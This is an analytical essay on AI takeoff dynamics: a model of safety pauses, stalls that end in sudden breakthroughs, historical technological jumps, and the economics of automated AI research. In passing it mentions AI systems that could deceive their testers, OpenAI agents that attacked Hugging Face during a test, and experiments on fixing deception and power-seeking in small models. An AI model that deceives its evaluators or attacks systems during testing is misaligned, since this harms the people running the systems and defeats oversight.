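where *K* is the laboratory's compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the research compute doubles the speed. The term φ(*F*) represents the help that AI gives to its own development. By the end of the takeoff, this makes research ten times as fast as at the beginning for the same compute. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the laboratory covers the second half of the climb in the last three.

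Safety knowledge, *S*, grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × σ × *y*(*s*).

Here σ is the monthly gain from the laboratory's usual safety effort, and *y*(*s*) increases with *s*, the share of compute that goes to safety research. The productivity of that research, *a*, is unknown. Gan sets it to 1 for a central case, so a value of 0.5 means the same work yields half as much.

The risk of catastrophe at any moment, given that none has happened yet, is

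risk rate = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is state risk and *k* is step risk. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves them. If researchers learn nothing during a slowdown, it spreads the same total step risk over more months and increases the total state risk. In Gan's scenario, a steady limit on capability research that stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30 without any such learning raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

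Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The answer takes four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk rate of 2.82 a month, high enough to make catastrophe about 94% likely within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, shared between three companies. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the risk 57-fold, or halve it 5.8 times.
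2. A laboratory normally spends 5% of its compute on safety. If it spent all of it, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Each halving would then take 2.9 months in the central case.
3. The 5.8 halvings would therefore take at least 17.2 months.
4. With a year's delay, the takeoff can last 30 months at most. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the central case, the necessary learning takes longer than that, and no policy can keep both promises.

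### Learning first, then replaying development

The 17.2 months is a minimum that no laboratory could achieve in practice, because one that spent all its compute on safety would never make its AI more capable. Gan therefore looks for a plan that could work. The laboratory stops capability research at the beginning of the takeoff and spends a year putting all its compute into safety. Its compute quadruples in that time. It can then repeat the original 18-month climb at the original speed with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the other 87.5% for safety. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late. (The laboratory could also spend the extra compute on a much faster and more dangerous restart, which Gan's plan rules out.)

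This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the central case. At that productivity bound, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe during the takeoff. In the central case, the chance is 2% under the plan and 75% at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither a workable plan nor a proof that none exists.

The ceiling alone would be poor protection, since 30 months at that level would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan does better because the risk stays well below the ceiling for most of the takeoff.

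In exchange for this safety, customers get nothing from the laboratory for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as in the central case, it would be enough for the laboratory to spend seven and a half months on safety first. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the remaining risk would be up to 8%.

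These inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the productivity of safety research is derived indirectly from the same source. The group judged that a strict regime of safety checks would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce this reduction, a month of research at the usual effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety work greatly reduces risk, and the 8% result follows from that assumption rather than providing independent evidence for it.

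Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk would make the sacrifice harder to justify, since there would be less risk to remove. It would not change the productivity the plan requires, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

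Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys, that inspectors can distinguish safety research from capability research, and that the danger ends with the takeoff. The most doubtful assumption may be that lessons from the first model apply equally well to all later ones. If half that knowledge stopped applying by the end of the takeoff, the plan would fail even in the central case. Byrnes predicts that AGI will come from a different kind of AI, which would be an extreme version of this problem.

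Gan's more durable result is that nobody can guarantee both low risk and a short delay without knowing the least that safety research is likely to achieve. Better evidence about that minimum would make a pause easier to plan and cheaper for customers.

### When is a month worth most?

The value of a short pause depends on how much people learn during it, how much risk still lies ahead, and how dangerous it is to stand still. For a pause after which development resumes as before, Gan writes the value of a month as

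*v* = *mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total risk still ahead and *w* is the state risk of the current model.

At the beginning of the takeoff, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so the value is 0.117, and the first month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. If the full-speed risk were 10% instead of 75% and researchers learned just as quickly, the first month would still lower it by about 0.8 points, which is roughly the reduction Carlsmith's test requires from a whole year.

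Later months of a pause help less, and from about month 16 of the 18, pausing does more harm than good. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little future risk is left for new knowledge to reduce.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who wants the pause to come late. Part of the difference is that Gan's takeoff begins when AI can already do all the work of software engineers, so even a pause in its first month would come long after the one campaigners wanted in 2023. Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous a powerful AI is while people wait. In Bostrom's basic model, AI causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so a finished AGI can sit in the laboratory without adding danger, whereas in Gan's model it adds danger every month. The July attack on Hugging Face supports Gan on this point, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

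Bostrom could still be right that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves the compute it uses for capability research to safety research. The table shows how much the pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75%, depending on when the pause begins.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin | Fall if the pause begins at once | Fall if it begins in the best month |
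|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the beginning | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the beginning | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is only three points. If these numbers are roughly right, pausing too early is a small mistake, but pausing too late could be a much larger one, because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. Bostrom assumes a much bigger jump in productivity, which would favour a later pause. But if MIRI is right that a sufficiently capable AI could deceive its testers, researchers might learn less from the finished system than he expects.

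Bostrom's better argument against an early pause is that people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Gan's model leaves out this political risk. It also gives the regulator a clear starting point for the takeoff, but a real government would have to recognise that point while companies were still arguing about whether the takeoff had begun.

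## How could a long stall end in a sudden breakthrough?

A government that waits for visible signs of a takeoff could see years of apparent calm first. Current AI may lack an idea that AGI requires. If so, capabilities would show no noticeable improvement while AI systems kept searching for it, and neither the public nor the laboratories would know how close the search was to success.

### The mechanism

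A long stall ends suddenly if five things happen in order:

1. Current methods level off short of AGI. Bigger models and longer training still bring small improvements, but not the missing ability.
2. The models are nevertheless good enough to do research. They can write code, run small experiments and suggest changes, even if most of the suggestions are poor.
3. Companies keep buying chips, so they can run more instances each year.
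4. The search shows nothing until it succeeds. A failed experiment leaves capabilities where they were, and the millionth failure looks the same from outside as the first.
5. A person or an instance finds the idea, and the company that has it applies it at once on all the hardware that has built up during the stall.

The first two steps require a model that is too limited to become AGI with more training but capable enough to help find what it lacks, which is a fairly narrow range. Today's models may be in this range for routine work, since OpenAI's agents complete, without help, almost half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But having new ideas is a different skill. A model may be excellent at improving LLMs, because it can quickly test each change on a benchmark, and still be unable to conceive a different kind of AI, which might not work at all until most of the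 pieces are in place.

A stall would also test investors' patience. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis expects the large laboratories to keep raising money for compute however bad the odds look, because only vast compute could make their bet on LLMs succeed. If investors gave up, companies would build fewer data centres, but the existing chips would still work. With fewer paying customers, some might become available for research.

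In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues for the last step. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and the release of ChatGPT. Most of that time was spent scaling up, but a laboratory that found a new method in 2030 would already have the compute. For example, if a laboratory's compute quadrupled every year through a three-year stall, it could start using the new method with 64 times the compute it had when the stall began. This assumes that the method suits the existing chips and that managers recognise its value early enough to give it those chips.

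### An example with numbers

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that the missing idea takes 30,000 researcher-years to find on average, and that each researcher-year has the same small chance of success however many have already failed. If *N* researchers search for *t* years, the chance that they find the idea is

1 − e^(−*Nt*/30,000).

With 1,000 researchers, the average wait is 30 years and the chance of success in any given year is about 3%. The search has a 37% chance of taking longer than 30 years.

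If 300,000 AI instances join the search, each worth a tenth of a human researcher, they add the equivalent of 30,000 researchers and bring the total to 31,000. The average wait falls from 30 years to 0.97 years, and the chance of success in the first year rises to about 64%. The speedup comes entirely from the number of instances, since the idea is as hard to find as before and each instance is less productive than a human researcher. The best available model is no more capable on the day the instances start work than it was the day before.

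The result depends heavily on how much an instance is worth:

| Who is searching | Equivalent number of researchers | Average wait | Chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1,000 | 30 years | 3% |
| The same people and 300,000 instances, each worth a hundredth of a researcher | 4,000 | 7.5 years | 12% |
| The same people and 300,000 instances, each worth a tenth of a researcher | 31,000 | 0.97 years | 64% |
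| The same people and 300,000 instances, each worth one researcher | 301,000 | About five weeks | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. All of them also assume that the work of many AI instances adds up, which overstates their combined output if they repeat each other's experiments or have to wait for the same chips.

AGI may need several ideas instead of one. Suppose it needs three, each taking 10,000 researcher-years on average, and nobody can start looking for the next until the previous one is found. For 1,000 people working alone, the chance of finding everything needed within a year drops from 3% with one idea to about one in 6,500 with three. For the 31,000, it drops only from 64% to 60%. Needing several ideas would therefore be little protection against a search this large, unless the first discoveries improved AI enough for people to notice.

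### What can people infer from years of failure?

Unlike in the example, nobody in reality knows how hard the idea is to find, so a long failure is evidence that it is very hard. The strength of that evidence depends on how much searching people have done, which may have little to do with how many years have passed.

Suppose an observer begins by treating every possible rate of discovery as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true rate is *r* discoveries per researcher-year, the chance of finding nothing in *T* researcher-years is e^(−*rT*). After a failed search, the observer gives each rate less weight in proportion to that chance, so high rates lose most. Averaging over the rates that remain, the chance that the next *s* researcher-years bring success is

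*s* / (*T* + *s*).

After 1,000 researchers have worked for 30 years without a breakthrough, *T* is 30,000 researcher-years. If they carry on alone, the chance of success in the next year is one in 31, or about 3%. If the 300,000 instances join them, the combined group does another 30,000 researcher-years of searching in 0.97 years, with a one in two chance of success in that time. The 30 years of failure have made the observer more pessimistic, but not enough to rule out a breakthrough within the year.

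Past failure is even less informative when the search is growing. If search effort has quadrupled every year for a long time, three quarters of all the searching so far happened in the last year, so a decade without a breakthrough is not much more discouraging than one year without one. The coming year would bring three times as much searching as all previous years combined, which gives a 75% chance of success by the same formula.

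These figures are probably too high. A uniform prior gives a lot of weight to the possibility that the idea is easy to find, and none to the possibility that the search can't succeed. The instances might all be looking in the wrong place, or the problem might need experiments that nobody can yet run. An observer who thought, after the 30 quiet years, that there was an even chance the search couldn't succeed would cut the estimate from one half to a quarter. If effort kept quadrupling for several more years without result, the formula would still give 75% each time, though by then a sensible person would no longer believe its assumptions.

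### Would a stall last, and what would end it?

Alexander thinks even people who are sure LLMs can't become AGI should not expect much extra time. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. The transformer dates from 2017, so the next advance of that size should come in about nine years, with a 25% chance of it coming within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects a wait of about 16 years, with a 25% chance of five or less.

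His rule is the same formula as the one above, with years in place of researcher-years. If research effort had always doubled every year and continued to do so, counting researcher-years would mean that the chance of another transformer-sized advance reached 25% in five months instead of three years. Alexander gives a reason to distrust the five-month figure. Most fields gain researchers over time, yet the interval between their big advances stays roughly constant, presumably because people make the easy discoveries first. If AI follows this pattern, much of the added effort will only make up for the growing difficulty. He still expects AI to advance faster than Lindy's law implies, because the number of researchers has grown faster than in any previous scientific field and AI systems are about to join them.

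The landmarks he lists get closer together over time. Forty-three years separate the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) from modern deep learning, and the later gaps are seven years, five and two. But the recent entries are smaller advances. The 2024 entry is chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it required no new kind of network. An idea of that size might end a stall, and nobody might call it a breakthrough until they saw the results.

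If scaling stopped working, Alexander expects only "a few months of confusion". Laboratories already know of many proposals for replacing LLMs but have had little reason to risk money on them while scaling works. They would then try them all, and progress would resume from where it had stopped, at about the old rate. On this view there would be no long stall and no great jump after it. But he offers no evidence that any of the proposals works. Investors have also already given large sums to people pursuing other approaches, such as LeCun and Silver, even though scaling has not failed.

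Ruthenis expects a longer wait, and guessed in 2025 that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. The approach that works could be a slight change to the design of LLMs or something completely different, and it could come from a large laboratory or a start-up. In *A Bear Case*, he is also sceptical that AI will find it. He examined early claims that models had made discoveries. In one case, the scientists had chosen a problem they knew had an easy solution, then picked the right hypothesis from those the model produced. He argues that models can generate good ideas but can't tell which ones are good.

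If he is right, 300,000 instances would produce a huge number of suggestions for 1,000 people to sort through, and each instance would be worth much less than a tenth of a researcher. Some OpenAI researchers have complained about their agents' taste, which supports his view, but Codex's suggestion for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a model can at least help with a central idea.

Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a method closer to the way the brain learns, has a different explanation for a sudden breakthrough. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that LLMs will help researchers find the new method as search engines and programming tools do. He doubts LLMs will find it themselves, and isn't sure it would matter much to his argument if they did. He expects the change to be abrupt because of how the new AI would learn. LLMs became useful early by imitating human text. A system that learns from scratch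 would seem worthless for most of its development, because LLMs would be better at everything people wanted it to do. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more.

He guesses that the new AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most. This might even happen in a single training run. Limits on automated research would not prevent it, because a few people with the right idea could make the breakthrough without a vast number of AI instances or a stockpile of chips.

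Byrnes asks people who expect gradual progress what would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of further effort. He can't think of anything. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* hopes that any system that learns as it goes will learn badly before it learns well, which would give people time to notice it. Another points out that several network designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale and that no much better design remains to be found. The reply was that all these designs may share a limit of the overall approach. The comparison is therefore better evidence against an improved transformer than against the very different method Byrnes has in mind.

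A third commenter was less worried, arguing that short predictions for AGI rest almost entirely on the success of LLMs. If LLMs fail, there is no compelling reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed to the cost of compute. A training run with roughly as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 at the time, and this commenter expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Many groups can now afford experiments on that scale, which neuroscientists of earlier decades could not. The commenter thought this alone justified no more than a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, but a higher chance when combined with LLMs, because a new approach could build on them.

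People who expect AGI soon may also think it needs new ideas. *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) compared a slow and a fast path. According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, even the fast path required several major technical breakthroughs. People who agree on how many ideas are missing can therefore still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they may disagree about how fast researchers, human or AI, can find them.

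### How often has technology jumped?

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that someone has already found the answer.

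The research group AI Impacts collected historical evidence on this question in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new value, the group calculated how many years early it arrived compared with the earlier trend. For example, if a measure stands at 600, has been rising by two a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the new value was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

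The group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but on average each trend had only one per thousand years.

Even this may exaggerate how common jumps are, because the group looked for technologies that seemed likely to have them and, as AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged, followed no formal selection procedure. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a "big" discontinuity. The post assumes that closer study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which would leave four in 50. A reply to the post suggested that this rate may still be too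 high.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. One trend was the ratings of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition, including the results of AlexNet, the neural network that won a contest in 2012 and helped to start the deep learning boom. AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier results. This is some evidence against sudden jumps in AI, but it comes from only two trends.

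Ten years is also too high a cut-off for judging danger. In Gan's model of the takeoff, a laboratory at full speed takes three months to get through the second half of the way to superhuman AI. A jump worth two years of progress could matter enormously, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. The historical record makes a jump worth a century of progress look unlikely, but it is weak evidence about jumps worth two or three years.

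Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough, offer the closest parallel to a stall. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the highest known temperature for superconduction rose slowly from 1911. Physicists understood a theory from 1957 to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. A year later a related one worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The average rise went from 0.4 kelvin a year to 5.7. Researchers had been looking mainly at the wrong class of material, and after they found the right one they made more than 200 years of progress, at the old rate, in about two years.

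Other jumps came from steady improvement that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane could reach 30 mph, about as fast as the quickest ocean liners of that decade, but early planes flew only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster and flew further for years without affecting the record time for crossing the Atlantic. When one had the range to cross without stopping, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI agents may have a similar threshold. An agent that has to ask a person for help at some point in every project can't finish the project until that person responds. If its reliability improves gradually until it no longer needs to ask, the pace of research could jump without a sudden gain in the agent's skills.

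Some jumps make little practical difference. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss and never filled its cargo holds. Grace found that jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, which averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. An AI benchmark score is more like a ship's size than its usefulness, so a sudden rise on one test is weak evidence of a jump in AI overall.

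A breakthrough may not bring immediate results. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and the next successful one came eight years later. A new AI method would be easier to copy than a cable, but its first version might still be too unreliable or expensive to run on every chip a company owns.

The old rate of progress often doesn't return after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace cautions that this is a quick observation that someone should check. If the pattern holds for AI, Alexander may be wrong to expect a new method to simply restore the old trend.

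### What could outsiders see during a stall?

A stall could appear to continue for months after a new method had begun to work, because companies choose when to release their models to the public. If a company stopped publishing research on a subject, outsiders could not tell whether it had found something important or was protecting a minor commercial advantage.

Byrnes expects very few warning signs. In his scenario, the new AI becomes superintelligent while its developers are still testing it. They have no product and need little money for chips, so neither sales figures nor new data centres would reveal their progress. The early research might be public, since he thinks the research that leads to AGI comes from people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. But it would be hard to distinguish from the many lines of research that go nowhere.

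Standard tests may not give much warning either. A reader of *A Bear Case* asked what would change Ruthenis's mind about LLMs, then complained that his answers amounted to waiting for AGI itself. Another commenter defended him, saying that researchers have repeatedly picked easier tests, such as chess, that AI later passed without general intelligence. But the commenter admitted that people therefore might not be able to tell AGI was close until the last moment.

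The historical cases suggest better measures to track. Grace notes that someone following rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the jump caused by the first intercontinental missile. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so rockets were bound to break the speed record as soon as they had the range. In August 1957, the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The equivalent for AI would be to track how often agents finish research projects without human help, and to work out in advance what happens when they almost always do.

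With superconductors, the first clue was a ceramic in 1986 that worked at a temperature not far above the previous record. It was surprising because few people expected that kind of material to superconduct, and theory seemed to forbid superconduction at that temperature. A small AI system that learned a task from far fewer examples than current theory could explain might deserve the same attention, even if it performed worse than an LLM. Because jumps tend to come with faster progress, the first surprise would be a reason to prepare for more.

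Newman also wanted people to look for particular events instead of arguing about dates. He wrote in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* that everyone seems sure when AGI will arrive, but they all disagree.

During a stall, the most useful thing to know would be how much effort is going into finding new methods. After ten years of steady effort without a breakthrough, the formula above gives a 9% chance of success in the eleventh. If effort had quadrupled every year and was about to do so again, it gives 75%. A government could not tell these cases apart by their results so far, so it would need to know how much compute and how many AI instances each company devotes to the search, and how good those instances are at it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on AI-led work and agent hours, but these cover all kinds of research, most of which is not a search for a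 missing idea.

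## Does adding AI researchers speed up discovery in proportion?

Counting the AI instances that are looking for new methods is useful only if people also know how much each extra instance speeds up the search. In the example of the missing idea, 31 times as many researchers cut a 30-year wait to about a year, because each researcher added as much as the one before. In real research, each extra researcher tends to add less, because two teams may make the same discovery and a month-long experiment takes a month however many researchers are waiting for the result. But AI researchers have an advantage that human researchers lack, because they can improve the methods used to produce and run them.

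### The feedback loop

Suppose AI instances find a way to run their model with half the computing power. Their company can then run twice as many instances on the same chips, and the larger group looks for the next improvement. The instances may also find better training methods, which make later instances more capable. During a stall, instances would not become much more capable, but they could still become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous.

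Progress may slow down all the same, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the equation that economists generally use to weigh these effects:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI methods, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, and lower if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

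If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which instances use it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. The growth rate of efficiency is then

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as methods improve, even without new chips. If λ is smaller, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, even though AI is still improving AI. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes roughly half as long as the first. If β is 0.6 instead, the tenth takes almost twice as long as the first.

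*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) expresses this condition as a single number, *r*. *r* is the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, which equals λ/β in the equation above. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. World population met this condition for most of history, because more people had more ideas about how to feed people. It took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

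For software, the evidence puts *r* close to the threshold. Past data give an *r* of about 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a type of optimisation), 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for general problem solvers. The note, from the research group Forethought, cites an overall estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and another range of 0.5 to 2 that allows for scarce compute. Davidson and colleagues conclude that better software alone has a roughly 50% chance of producing accelerating progress, if nobody deliberately slows it. Taken by itself, a loop in which AI designs better chips has a 65% chance, and one in which AI and robots build more chips has an 80% chance, although new chip factories take years to build.

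AI researchers disagree too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than employees of frontier companies, although 20 of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some of those 25 had published on the subject, so the group may be unusually interested in the risk.

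### Duplicated work and the longer wait

If two teams test the same idea at the same time, the second test adds almost nothing. Economists represent this by setting λ below 1. In Gan's model of the takeoff, for example, research speed rises with the square root of the compute used. If the search for the missing idea works this way, 31 times as many researchers make it only 5.6 times as fast, and the 30-year wait falls to 5.4 years instead of one.

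| How speed rises with the number of researchers | Speed with 31 times as many | Average wait | Chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 31 times | 0.97 years | 64% |
| Three-quarter power (λ = 0.75) | 13 times | 2.3 years | 35% |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 5.6 times | 5.4 years | 17% |
| Fourth root (λ = 0.25) | 2.4 times | 12.7 years | 8% |

If the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the number of researchers, cutting the average wait to one year would take 900 times as many researchers as at the start. That means about nine million AI instances, if each does a tenth as much research as a person.

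The square-root discount is less reassuring when the number of AI instances keeps growing. If that number quadruples every year, the search still doubles in speed every year. The chance of success then reaches one half after 1.8 years, compared with 3.7 years if the number stays the same.

Nobody has measured λ for AI research. The figures in Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) imply that it is below 0.5, the value for a square root. Frontier laboratories had a few hundred people working on software research at the time, and automation could quickly give them the equivalent of millions. Yet Forethought cites estimates of only a 2- to 20-fold initial speedup. If the workforce grows about ten-thousandfold, this corresponds to a λ between 0.08 and 0.33, and the 30-year wait in the example would fall only to between 10 and 23 years. Forethought calls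 the speedup estimates very speculative, and they account for the time and compute that experiments take as well as for duplicated work.

### Experiments take time and chips

More researchers can't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

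Training a top AI model takes about three months, according to Forethought. If a new method needs five full training runs, each planned from the results of the previous one, it takes at least 15 months to develop, whether a thousand AI instances work on it or a million. Developers can run many experiments much faster on small models, but a company may not trust a new kind of AI until it has been tested at full scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each trip round the feedback loop takes some minimum time, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't approach infinity by a fixed date, as it does in many simpler models.

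AI researchers also run on chips that their experiments need. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Suppose a laboratory uses 10% of its research chips to run AI instances and 90% for their experiments. If it raises the share for instances to 50%, it has five times as many researchers, but each has only a ninth as much compute for experiments. Whether this speeds up discovery depends on how far careful thinking can replace trial and error. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from companies' spending, but their results were inconclusive.

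Small experiments are also an imperfect guide to large models. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods had cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. A million AI instances testing ideas on small models could therefore discard a method that would work well on a large one.

### Copies that think alike

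In the example of the missing idea, each researcher has an independent chance of success. Instances of one model are far from independent, because they share training and tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell compares them to a hundred Einsteins, who might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how strongly instances of one model can converge on the same ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed took the same basic approach of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95%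 used one family of training techniques. The agents followed whichever approach dominated the published literature.

This did no obvious harm to their scores, which kept rising even as the range of ideas narrowed slightly. But the literature already contained good approaches to these problems. The missing idea isn't in the literature, so a search that concentrates on popular methods could miss it for a long time. Companies can get their instances to try more varied ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the agents proposed more unusual ones, which worked as well or better on the benchmarks. In a separate behavioural test, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

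### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

In most models of automated research, including those with a low λ, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on either the researchers and their equipment or the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. He calls these tools parallelization technology.

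Suppose the available tools let only the equivalent of 5,000 people search productively for the missing idea at once. The average wait is then six years, whether the company runs enough instances to equal 31,000 people or 301,000.

Better tools raise this ceiling, so the outcome depends on how quickly they improve once AI does the research:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
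|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | It accelerates as in the usual models |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | It still accelerates, but more gradually |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. He expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over from people, because new instances need no training period and can share code and experiment logs. Sharing seemed to help on a small scale in the Anthropic experiment, where the five agents working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results and 17% when they couldn't, although this compares single runs.

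Trammell suggests testing this directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, and recording when extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work. Companies that already run thousands of agents could do this cheaply, and the result would help determine which row of the waiting-time table is closest to the truth.

### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

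Nine economists, Trammell among them, have made a rough estimate of the whole loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff or compute. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation can be put in three steps:

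1. Research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been roughly tripling each year. Doubling efficiency has therefore taken about a doubling of effort, which is an *r* of about 1.
2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores 4.5 points higher must roughly double research effort again. This works out at about 15% more research productivity for each point.

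The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated how much Claude helped them.

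Later estimates by employees could change the answer. The 12-fold gain reported in METR's polls at Anthropic is weak evidence, but over the same 16 points it would come to 17% per point, which is above the 15% threshold. However, the newest model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, and if it is at least 18 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure falls below 15% again.

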